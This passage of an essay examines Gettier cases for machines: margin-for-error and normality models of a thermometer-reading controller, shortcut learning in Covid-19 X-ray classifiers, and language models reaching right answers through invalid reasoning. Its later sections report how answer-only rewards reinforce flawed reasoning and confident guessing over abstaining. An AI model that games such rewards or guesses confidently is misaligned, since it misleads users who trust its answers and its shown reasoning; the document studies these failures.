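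They also point out that Williamson's model has a similar oddity. When the room and the reading are both at 20 °C, the controller knows that the room isn't at 22.001 °C. If the room warms by a thousandth of a degree while the reading stays the same, the controller loses this knowledge. They argue that any model of this kind must allow either knowledge at the cliff edge or knowledge that vanishes after an arbitrarily small change. They regard the second as at least as strange as the first.

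### When the maximum error is known

Nagel (2012), in *Motivating Williamson's Model Gettier Cases*, identifies two assumptions that Williamson's verdicts depend on, which she calls Modesty and Distance. Modesty is the assumption that the agent doesn't know the exact value even when the reading is exact, and Distance is the assumption that the agent knows less as the error grows. Modesty makes sense for any agent whose instrument can give the same reading at slightly different temperatures. Distance is plausible if larger errors make the agent's beliefs riskier, but this requires the agent not to know how large an error can be.

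Suppose an agent knows that its thermometer is never off by more than 5 °C. It reads 15.1 °C in a 10.1 °C room and concludes that the room is at least 10.1 °C. The real temperature is at the very edge of the possible range, but the belief could not have been false given that reading, because the thermometer would not read 15.1 °C in a colder room. The agent therefore knows just as much as it would have with an exact reading.

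If "accurate to within 2 degrees when it works" is a hard limit, and the controller knows that its thermometer is working, then at 21 °C it knows that the room is at most 22 °C. If the phrase means only that most errors are below 2 degrees, Distance becomes plausible again and the case for Williamson's verdict is stronger. The usual description of an instrument's margin of error doesn't specify which is meant.

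Nagel thinks that human perceivers are usually in the second position. They can tell to some extent how far to trust their senses, because a perception that is clear and easy to process tends to be more accurate. A person can judge an object's temperature better by holding it in the palm than by brushing it with an elbow, and will usually be more cautious when using the elbow. But people can also misjudge how far to trust their senses. Henry sees his barn clearly, and nothing about the experience gives him a reason to look more closely.

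### Other objections to Williamson's model

Cohen and Comesaña also object that the known range grows on both sides. If the reading is 20 °C and the room gets warmer, they see no clear reason for the controller to become less sure that the room is not very cold. In their model the lower limit stays at 18 °C, so a thermometer that reads 10 degrees too low still lets the controller know that a 30 °C room is at least 18 °C. Weatherson thinks it odd that such a bad measurement gives such a precise result in one direction, though he doesn't think this settles the matter.

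He also defends centering the range on the reading instead of on the real value. Suppose the scale has a margin of 10 grams and reads 834 when the object weighs 830. The width of the known range is the same either way, but the difference shows up in what the user knows that she knows that she knows:

| Center of the range | Knows | Knows that she knows that she knows |
|---|---|---|
| The reading | 820–848 g | 800–868 g |
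| The real weight | 816–844 g | 732–904 g |

When the real weight is at the center, the range roughly doubles at each further level. Weatherson finds it implausible that a fairly accurate measurement could leave someone so ignorant about their own knowledge.

Another objection concerns what the agent can know about itself. With an exact reading, the controller knows that the room is at most 22 °C but doesn't believe that it knows this, and it knows that it lacks this belief. In Williamson's model, it therefore knows something of the form "the room is at most 22 °C, and I do not believe that I know it", which would be a very strange thing to say. Cohen and Comesaña report that Williamson compares this to an officer who gives an order and adds that he doesn't believe he has the authority to give it, though he may in fact have it. Cohen and Comesaña answer that the comparison explains at most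 why the sentence sounds bad, not how anyone could know what it expresses.

Cohen and Comesaña also disagree with Williamson about what it means to be justified. Williamson thinks that only knowledge is fully justified, and that an agent with a mistaken reading merely has an excuse. He compares the agent to a careful surgeon who kills a patient because someone has switched the labels on two bottles. Cohen and Comesaña ask us to imagine a second surgeon, who simply assumes that the nearest bottle is the right one. Both surgeons think they are doing the right thing, but only the first has an excuse, because only the first had good reason to think so. Cohen and Comesaña think we need the ordinary idea of rational belief to explain why a Gettier subject is blameless, and that a rational belief can be fully justified without being knowledge. A controller that applies its calibrated range to a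 misleading reading is like the first surgeon.

Defenders of the three-part analysis can respond more directly by rejecting Williamson's rule about which worlds an agent can't rule out and choosing one that produces no Gettier cases. Simpson (2024), in *A note on Williamson’s Gettier cases in epistemic logic*, argues that this is reasonable. Under one such rule, the only temperatures the agent can't rule out are the real one and those in its believed range. The agent then knows exactly those of its beliefs that are true.

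But this rule has odd results for bad readings. If the reading is 20 °C in a 25 °C room, the controller can't rule out 18 to 22 °C or exactly 25 °C, yet it knows that the room isn't at 24 °C. Weatherson rejects a different rule because it leaves a similar gap, as if a terrible measurement could rule out the values in between. The formal model supports Gettier's conclusion only for someone who already finds its rule more plausible than the alternatives. Williamson's 2015 paper *A Note on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic* extended his argument to theories on which an agent can have justification for each of several claims but not for all of them together, as can happen when a claim is justified if its probability is above a threshold.

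As they stand, none of these models can represent a stuck thermometer. If the thermometer is stuck at 20 °C and the room happens to be at 20 °C, the error is zero, so the controller counts as knowing that the room is at most 22 °C, just as it would with a working thermometer. Williamson explicitly assumes that the same perceptual mechanism operates in every world, so his model covers inaccurate readings but not a broken thermometer. To include one, we need worlds that also differ in whether the thermometer is working, and some way to compare those worlds.

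### Ranking worlds by normality

A working thermometer calls for no special explanation, while a stuck one does, and three thermometers stuck at the same value call for even more. In the normality framework of Goodman and Salow, such differences determine what an agent believes and knows. The framework has four parts:

- **Evidence.** The agent's evidence rules out some worlds for certain. The rest are its evidential possibilities, which always include the actual world.
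- **Belief.** The agent rules out every evidential possibility that is *sufficiently* less normal than some other one. It believes whatever is true in all the worlds that remain.
- **Knowledge that iterates.** For the agent to know a claim, the claim must be true in all the worlds that its beliefs leave open, and in every evidential possibility at least as normal as the actual world.
- **Knowledge with a margin for error.** The claim must also be true in worlds that are less normal than the actual one, but not sufficiently less normal.

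The first definition of knowledge follows Stalnaker and the second follows Williamson. Goodman and Salow don't choose between them. Under both, what an agent knows depends on how normal its situation is, although the agent can't tell how normal that is. It can rule out a great deal in a highly normal world, but in a strange one it has to leave open every possibility that is at least as normal.

To apply this, we need to know which worlds are more normal and what counts as sufficiently more. Goodman and Salow derive both from probability. They begin with a question, such as "On which toss will the coin land heads?" The *likeliness* of a world is the probability, given the evidence, of the answer that is true in that world. More likely worlds are more normal. The *typicality* of a world is the total probability of all the worlds that are no more normal than it is. A world *w* is then sufficiently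 more normal than a world *v* if:

> 1 − typicality(*v*) / typicality(*w*) ≥ *t*

Here *t* is a threshold such as 0.99. The most normal worlds have a typicality of 1, so the agent's beliefs rule out exactly the worlds with a typicality of 1 − *t* or less. So anything the agent believes has a probability of at least *t*.

### Tossing a coin until it lands heads

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then stops. The probability that this happens on toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ, so earlier tosses are more normal. The typicality of toss *n* is the probability that the coin takes at least *n* tosses, which is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With a threshold of 0.99:

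1. The typicality of toss 7 is 1/64, or about 0.016. This is more than 0.01, so the agent leaves it open.
2. The typicality of toss 8 is 1/128, or about 0.008. This is less than 0.01, so the agent rules it out, along with all later tosses.
3. The agent therefore believes that the coin will land heads within 7 tosses, which has a probability of about 0.992.

If the coin lands heads on toss 3, the agent's belief that it will land heads within 7 tosses is true. The agent knows this under the definition on which knowledge iterates. Under the definition with a margin for error, the agent knows only that the coin will land heads within 9 tosses, because first landing heads on toss 9 is not sufficiently less normal than doing so on toss 3. The belief is then justified and true but not known, as in Williamson's thermometer case.

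If the agent sees the first toss land tails, it stops believing that the coin will land heads by toss 7 and instead believes that it will land heads somewhere on tosses 2 to 8. It gives up the old belief even though a tail on the first toss was compatible with everything it believed. Standard theories of belief revision forbid this, because they require an agent to keep its old beliefs when it learns something compatible with them. Goodman and Salow think their result is right, and it seems right here, since after one tail the chance of needing 7 more tosses to get heads is the same as it was at the start.

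The method also works for measurements. No exact temperature has a positive probability, so Goodman and Salow rank temperatures by the height of the probability curve. If the curve is bell-shaped and centered on the reading, and the threshold is about 0.9545, the agent believes the true value is within two standard deviations of the reading. If the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, a reading of 20 °C gives a believed range of 18 to 22 °C. We assumed this range above, but here it follows from the distribution of errors and the threshold.

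The known range depends on the definition of knowledge. At 21 °C, Stalnaker's definition gives 18 to 22 °C. The version with a margin for error gives about 17.6 to 22.4 °C, which is narrower than the 17 to 23 °C of Williamson's original rule. Under the version with a margin for error, the controller still doesn't know that the room is at most 22 °C, so the Gettier-like error remains.

### The question makes a difference

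Deriving belief from a probability threshold usually conflicts with closure, the principle that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs taken together, as in the lottery paradox. Goodman and Salow keep both high probability and closure by making knowledge relative to a question. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin until it lands heads. An agent can know that a particular coin will take at most 7 tosses, relative to the question of how many tosses that coin will take. The agent can know this about each coin, but there may be no single question relative to which it knows all 100 facts, so it can't always combine them.

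They illustrate the effect with ten coins. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent has these beliefs before anyone tosses a coin:

| Question | Total number of tails | When the last coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly will happen to each coin? | 0–18 | Toss 1–19 |
| How many tails will there be in total? | 2–18 | Toss 1–19 |
| How long until every coin has landed heads? | 1–70 | Toss 2–8 |

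Asking how long the tosses will take gives the agent more precise beliefs about the time, but much vaguer ones about the number of tails.

A question that is too detailed can prevent the agent from ruling out an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose a bag contains a fair coin and a double-headed one, and someone is about to draw one at random and toss it 100 times. If the question is which coin it is and exactly what sequence will come up, the fair coin landing heads every time is as normal as any other sequence from that coin, so the agent can't rule it out beforehand. The agent can rule it out if the question is only which coin it is and how many heads will come up. After seeing 100 heads, the agent can conclude that the coin is double-headed even with the detailed question, because that is now about 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the coin being fair.

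Ranking answers by probability can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose Alice has 999 tickets in a lottery and each of a million other people has 1,000. Alice is slightly less likely to win than anyone else, so if the question is who will win, the agent can know that she will lose but can't know this about any of the others. Goodman and Salow admit that this is odd. They prefer a stricter rule, on which one world counts as sufficiently more normal than another only if it is also much more likely, but they leave it out of their main account for simplicity.

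### The stuck thermometer and the cost of a simple question

Suppose again that the reading is 20 °C and the thermometer is working with a probability of 0.99. Let the question be whether the thermometer works and whether the room is at most 22 °C. With a threshold of 0.99, the results are:

| World | Probability | Typicality | Knows the room is at most 22 °C, if knowledge iterates | Knows it, with a margin for error |
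|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer works | 0.99 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Stuck, room at most 22 °C | 0.006 | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| Stuck, room above 22 °C | 0.004 | 0.004 | No | No |

In all three worlds, the controller believes that its thermometer works and that the room is at most 22 °C. In the second row, the belief about the room is true by luck. It isn't knowledge under the definition with a margin for error, because a hot room with a stuck thermometer is not sufficiently less normal than a cool one. This is the result we want, and we could not get it from a threshold on the probability of the claim alone.

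Under the definition on which knowledge iterates, the lucky belief is knowledge, but only because of the climate. If the two small probabilities were swapped, so that a room with a stuck thermometer was more likely to be hot, the hot room would be more normal and the controller could not rule it out. It is hard to believe that a warmer climate should affect whether a lucky belief is knowledge.

The good verdict also depends on asking about the thermometer. Suppose the question is just whether the room is at most 22 °C. "Yes" has a probability of 0.996, so the controller believes it and counts as knowing it whenever it is true, even in the second row. Goodman and Salow acknowledge that, for any claim, if the question is just whether the claim is true, knowing it requires only that it is true and probable enough. Gettier-like cases then count as knowledge, just as they did under the threshold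 definition. They suggest that one could deny that any context supplies such a question, though they note that some philosophers think knowledge really is this easy to have in some contexts.

This is a serious difficulty for a machine, because its users often ask the bare question. They want to know whether the room is cool and may not care about the thermometer. If their interests determine the question, the normality framework cannot distinguish a lucky answer from a sound one.

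### What a designer would have to supply

To use the reading-and-reality model, a designer needs a margin for error and a way to measure how far a reading is from the truth. The distance is obvious for a temperature or a position, but it is unclear what it would mean for an image classifier that answers "cat" or "dog" to be slightly wrong. The designer also has to establish whether the margin is the same in all conditions and whether it is a strict limit or an estimate, since Nagel's objection depends on which of the two it is. Williamson says that an agent is normally uncertain about its own margin, but that there is no obvious way to decide how uncertain the agent in a model should be.

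The normality framework requires a list of possible worlds, a probability for each, a threshold and a question. Engineers can estimate some of the probabilities from records of failures. The question is harder to choose, and Goodman and Salow say that how context determines it is an urgent problem for further research. A designer who wants to detect luck would have to mention in the question every part of the machine that might fail. The designer would therefore have to work out in advance what a sound belief depends on, as when deciding what "correct" covers in the definition of defeasible knowledge.

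## How training produces classifiers that are right for the wrong reason

A designer who connects a thermometer to a controller decides what the controller's conclusions depend on, but nobody makes that decision for a neural network. Engineers supply examples labeled with the right answers, and training adjusts the network until its outputs agree with the labels. Only agreement counts, so any feature that predicts the label is as good as the feature that makes the label correct. Researchers call a feature a *shortcut* if it predicts the right answer in the training data but is not connected to what makes the answer right. A network that relies on a shortcut can have an excellent test record, and in this section a belief counts as justified if it comes from a method with such a record.

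### A controller that learns to follow the lights

Suppose an engineer trains a controller to decide whether a room is at most 22 °C, using a cheap thermometer and a light sensor. The thermometer correctly shows whether the room is cool or hot in 90 per cent of hours. The light sensor shows whether the lights are on. In the building where the engineer collects the data, people mostly use the room on hot afternoons, so in 95 per cent of hours the lights are either off in a cool room or on in a hot one. The lights themselves hardly heat the room.

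If cool and hot hours are equally common and the two inputs go wrong independently, 1,000 hours divide up as follows:

| Thermometer | Lights | Hours in the training building | Hours in a building where the lights are unrelated to the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 | 450 |
| Right | Wrong | 45 | 450 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 50 |

The inputs disagree in 140 of the training hours, and the lights are right in 95 of those. A classifier therefore gets the most answers right by following the lights whenever the inputs disagree, which means always following the lights. This gives 950 correct answers, or 95 per cent, against 900 for the thermometer. A test on new hours from the same building gives the same percentage.

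In the second building, the controller is right in 500 of 1,000 hours, no better than a coin toss. A controller that followed the thermometer would still be right in 900.

Training usually rewards accurate confidence too, so the controller uses the thermometer to adjust how sure it is, but never to change its answer. It becomes 99.4 per cent confident when the inputs agree and 68 per cent confident in the lights when they disagree. In the second building, it is right 90 per cent of the time when they agree and 10 per cent of the time when they disagree.

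Better data can fix this. If 12 per cent of the training hours came from buildings like the second one, the lights would match the temperature in only 89.6 per cent of training hours, and following the thermometer would be the better strategy. But if the lights had matched the temperature in every training hour, nothing in the data would have favoured using the thermometer.

### Detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays

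In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such networks had learned. X-rays of Covid-19 patients were scarce, so developers had typically taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. The collection an image came from therefore almost perfectly matched its diagnosis, and any systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, predicted the diagnosis too.

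DeGrave and his co-authors trained networks on Dataset I, which was assembled in much the same way. For Dataset II, they took both kinds of image from one region of Spain and expected to find fewer shortcuts.

| Dataset | Main source of negative images | Source of positive images |
|---|---|---|
| I | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 images from one US hospital | GitHub-COVID: 408 images from journal articles and websites, 312 of them positive |
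| II | PadChest: 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 images from several hospitals in the same region |

They tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random positive image than to a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues reported these averages:

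| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

At new hospitals, the networks trained on Dataset I lost about half their advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. Those trained on Dataset II lost about 60 per cent of theirs, even though that dataset's images came from a single region.

A drop like this could have other causes. Complex networks may be especially prone to learning accidental patterns, but simpler models had the same problem. The task might also have changed, because X-rays in journal articles tend to show visible signs of Covid-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the X-ray shows no sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabeled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted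 such signs. Networks trained with the new labels scored 0.74 on Dataset I instead of 0.70, so most of the gap remained.

### What the X-ray networks used

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that indicate the patient's left or right side, as well as the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for Covid-19. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had earlier found that networks could use differences in text like these letters to detect pneumonia.

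DeGrave and colleagues then trained another kind of network to make negative images look positive, and vice versa. The network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed letters and altered the borders of the image. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

Lastly, the researchers edited some images by hand. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, and they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images. Converted to probabilities, the network's outputs changed as follows:

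| Edit | Probability of Covid-19 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image with letters from a positive one | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 2 |
| Negative image with the shoulders moved up | About 1 in 76,000 | About 1 in 120 |
| Positive image with letters from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |

As a control, the researchers made 1,000 similar changes with random patches of the same size, which almost always had a smaller effect. The figures in the table come from individual images, so they show that letters and shoulders can strongly affect the output, but not how often these features determine it.

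Even the scores at new hospitals may partly reflect shortcuts. Networks could recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC above 0.9, even in the dataset they had not trained on. If men are more likely than women to have Covid-19 in both datasets, a network can score better in both by recognizing men. The networks had already lost about half their performance at new hospitals, so DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

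These networks probably did little harm. Alex DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such models were rarely or never used clinically, although several hospitals had installed at least one, COVID-Net, possibly only for research.

Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. In tests with these networks, contrast and sharpness predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, supplied the positive images in Dataset II. Some of that dataset's problems may therefore have come from combining BIMCV with another collection, although BIMCV could still contain other kinds of shortcut.

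Classifiers do not always perform much worse at new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six imaging studies published between 2022 and 2025. In one of them, a network that distinguished Covid-19, influenza and normal lungs on CT scans had an AUC of 0.91 on its own data and 0.90 on data from elsewhere. Such a small drop makes it unlikely that the network relied much on shortcuts peculiar to one hospital, but the comparison would not reveal a shortcut that works at both.

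### Clever Hans effects without labels

Many newer systems build on a model trained on a large set of images without labels for the final task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and engineers train small classifiers on those numbers. If the shared model relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may rely on the same shortcut.

Researchers often call being right for the wrong reason a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to unintentional cues in his handler's posture and expression, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied the name to machine-learning models in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019).

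In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the effect in models trained without task labels. They trained a Covid-19 classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned from medical images and their captions. Their data combined a large US collection of negative X-rays with images from GitHub. On a balanced test set of 140 images, the classifier's accuracy was 88.6 per cent. It was right about all 45 US images but wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the GitHub images without Covid-19, a rough figure because there were only 25 of them.

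To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues traced which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. In the pairs of Covid-19 X-rays shown in their paper, the similarity came from text that appeared on both images. Unlike comparing accuracy between the two sources, this method did not require knowing where each image came from.

Researchers have also found shortcuts in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned to match different crops of the same image, compared the photographs by the trucks themselves. On photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people in the pictures instead of the fish.

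Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training tasks than to accidents in the data. Text and faces in an image help a model match it with its caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph helps a model match two crops of it. These features would still help if the model were trained on more images of the same kind.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied programs that detect manufacturing defects by comparing a product's image with images of sound products. One simple program, which compared pixels directly, relied partly on fine-grained noise. When the researchers switched to a smoother method of resizing images, this noise disappeared and the share of defects the program missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, even though the image quality had improved. Blurring the images before analysis removed nearly all of the loss in performance. Kauffmann and colleagues describe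 their work as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every defect-detection model it examined.

The CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins models in these tests were versions of ResNet-50, a network design from 2015. The results show that training without task labels does not prevent shortcuts, but the effects may be stronger or weaker in the much larger models now in use.

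### Equal test scores, different behavior

These experiments also show that a test score can be a poor guide to how a model will behave when conditions change. The scores for trucks and fish are percentages of correct answers, while those for defects are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed defects and false alarms.

| Task and change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
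| Trucks, with a logo added to every image | CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| | Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Fish, using only images with people and rebalancing the classes | SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| | Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Defects, with smoother resizing | PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| | Pixel comparison, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| | Pixel comparison, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |

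The three defect detectors had almost equal test scores before the change, and someone who chose the one with the highest score would have picked the one that scored lowest afterward.

The models in the table differ in design, but the same thing can happen with a single design. Alexander D'Amour and his co-authors call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the controller's thermometer had been right in 95 per cent of hours, as the lights were. Following either would then give the same score, and the random settings at the start of training could determine which one the controller follows. In the second building, a controller that follows the thermometer would still score 95 per cent, but one that follows the lights would score 50 per cent.

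The published Covid-19 networks were hard to audit because researchers often released instructions for building a network instead of the trained network itself. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that training involves randomness, so one set of instructions can produce a range of different models. He and his colleagues ended up creating and auditing hundreds of models.

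### Is a shortcut a Gettier case?

Suppose a hospital installs a network to read X-rays because of its excellent test score, and the network correctly diagnoses a patient with Covid-19 from the letters on the image. The hospital's belief that she has Covid-19 is true and justified, but the letters have nothing to do with her lungs.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, distinguishes this from the similar case of the stopped clock. Reading a clock is a good way to tell the time, and it fails in that case because the clock has stopped. The network's method itself depends on luck, so the problem can affect every patient.

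Vandenburgh suggests a comparison with the Blue Bus case, a standard example in the philosophy of law. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Someone who always blamed the company would usually be right. Yet this evidence seems too weak to hold the company liable. Vandenburgh argues that it cannot provide knowledge, because it would be the same if another company's bus had caused the crash.

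The comparison with the bus company fits some classifiers very well. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 98 per cent of the time without examining anyone. The comparison fits the X-ray networks less well, because the company's share is the same for every crash, while the letters vary from image to image. In the training data, the letters indicate which collection an image came from, and the collection nearly determines the diagnosis, so it is no accident that a network using the letters is right on those images, even though its reason is medically bad.

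When a hospital puts the same letters on every X-ray, the letters don't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, and the hospital is in much the same position as the man with the stopped clock. This is a Gettier case if the developers' test score is enough to justify the hospital's belief, because the belief is then justified but true by luck. If justification requires a record from patients like the hospital's own, the belief was never justified, so this is not a Gettier case.

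A network can also use an irrelevant feature without its answers being lucky. Vandenburgh imagines a program that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "1" if the result is above 0.5. The result is 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, and 0 when *x* is 0, so *y* can change the result but never the answer, which is always right. Similarly, the network still gave the positive X-ray in the swapping experiment a 98.8 per cent probability of Covid-19 after the image lost its original letters. That answer did not depend on the letters alone, though it may have depended on other shortcuts.

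### The case for relying on a stable correlation

Reliabilists can object that it doesn't matter why a method works as long as it keeps working. A network might judge from an X-ray that a patient is elderly, and so more likely to have Covid-19. DeGrave told the Allen School that this shortcut is "not wrong per se", although a doctor would not expect it and could be misled. Vandenburgh accepts that a program could be very reliable in practice even if it distinguishes gulls from warblers by the water in the background.

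Ordinary instruments rely on correlations too. A mercury thermometer measures how far a liquid has expanded, and few people would deny that we can learn the temperature from it. That correlation holds because heat makes mercury expand, so it will also hold elsewhere. The letters correlated with Covid-19 only because different people had marked the images in the two collections. A reliabilist can accept this distinction and say that using the letters was wrong because the correlation was unstable.

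A correlation can be stable in one place and not in another. Vandenburgh describes a network that detects Covid-19 well but mistakes SARS for it. Where SARS is very rare, this hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of Covid-19 could easily have been wrong, because the network would have given the same answer for a SARS patient. As with Henry's barn, whether the answer counts as knowledge depends on what else is nearby. The developers cannot settle this with their test score, which describes only the patients they tested.

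The Blue Bus case is harder for reliabilists, because the company's share of the buses could stay at 80 per cent for decades without making the evidence seem any better. They could reply that 80 per cent is too low, or that our reluctance is about fairness to defendants rather than knowledge. The lottery case counts against both replies, because knowledge seems to be missing there too, even though the probability is far higher and nobody is on trial. Vandenburgh thinks the practical difference is that statistical evidence does not entitle anyone to stop inquiring. The court should look for an eyewitness, and by the same reasoning, a hospital whose network relies on the letters should give the patient a laboratory test.

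## Correct answers from invalid reasoning in language models

Unlike the X-ray networks, which gave only a diagnosis, a language model usually writes out its reasoning, so a reader can check the argument as well as the answer. Sometimes only the answer is right. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives an example from a model's training. The model had to work out how many hours Jo needs to finish a 210-page book if she is on page 90 now and was on page 60 an hour ago. It correctly found that she has 120 pages left. It then wrote that she had read 60 − 90 = −30 pages, dropped the minus sign without comment, and divided 120 by 30 to get the correct answer, 4 hours.

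Researchers call a solution with a correct final answer but invalid reasoning a *false-positive solution*. Such solutions are a natural place to look for Gettier-like errors, because a reader who trusts the reasoning has what looks like good evidence for a true conclusion. But some involve little luck, because the model had another, more reliable way of getting the answer.

### What a reward for the final answer reinforces

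Many current models learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The model writes several different solutions to a training problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the model so that solutions like the ones that scored well become more likely.

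The program doesn't check the reasoning, so the average reward for a way of solving problems is the share of problems on which it produces the right answer. Suppose a model can either derive its answers step by step, which works 60 per cent of the time, or give partly memorized answers, which are right 80 per cent of the time. Training will make the second method more common, just as it led the controller to follow the lights. A mistake that doesn't change the final answer, such as Jo's −30 pages, also gets the full reward, so this training doesn't remove it.

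Rewarding a model for correct answers is popular because a program can check them with little computation. Valid reasoning is often the most dependable way to reach a correct answer, and when it is, the reward encourages it.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Scoring only the final answer also encourages guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. Answering is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and so has a higher expected score than leaving the answer blank.

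The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer:

> expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). For an answer with a 0.6 probability of being right, the results are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if *p* is above | Expected score at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
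| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI published these results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column applies a penalty of 1:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini by number of right answers, but it was right on only 24 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 46 per cent for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

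Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered the share of right answers for all four models, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the questions stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 per error, the safeguard raised all four scores. With rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough if it is overconfident.

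Developers can also change the reward used in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But guessing remains common. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, a record at the time, but had a "hallucination rate" of 86 per cent. If that is the share of the other 43 per cent that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, it gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all questions and declined to answer about 6 per cent.

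A language model that guesses a birthday correctly is lucky, but its own belief is not a Gettier case, because a 1 in 365 chance doesn't justify the belief. But a user who sees a confident date from a model that is usually right may be justified in believing it. The user's belief would then be justified but true by luck, as in a Gettier case.

### Six kinds of false-positive solution

The most detailed study of invalid solutions is by Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. They then collected 680 of its solutions, four for each of 170 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions.

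Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which flawed solutions reached right answers. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics judged the solutions and classified the flawed ones, and could propose types that were not on the list. They set aside five problems, most of them too hard for them to judge. The final list has six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
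| Outcome irrelevance | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero; in fact *x* is 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
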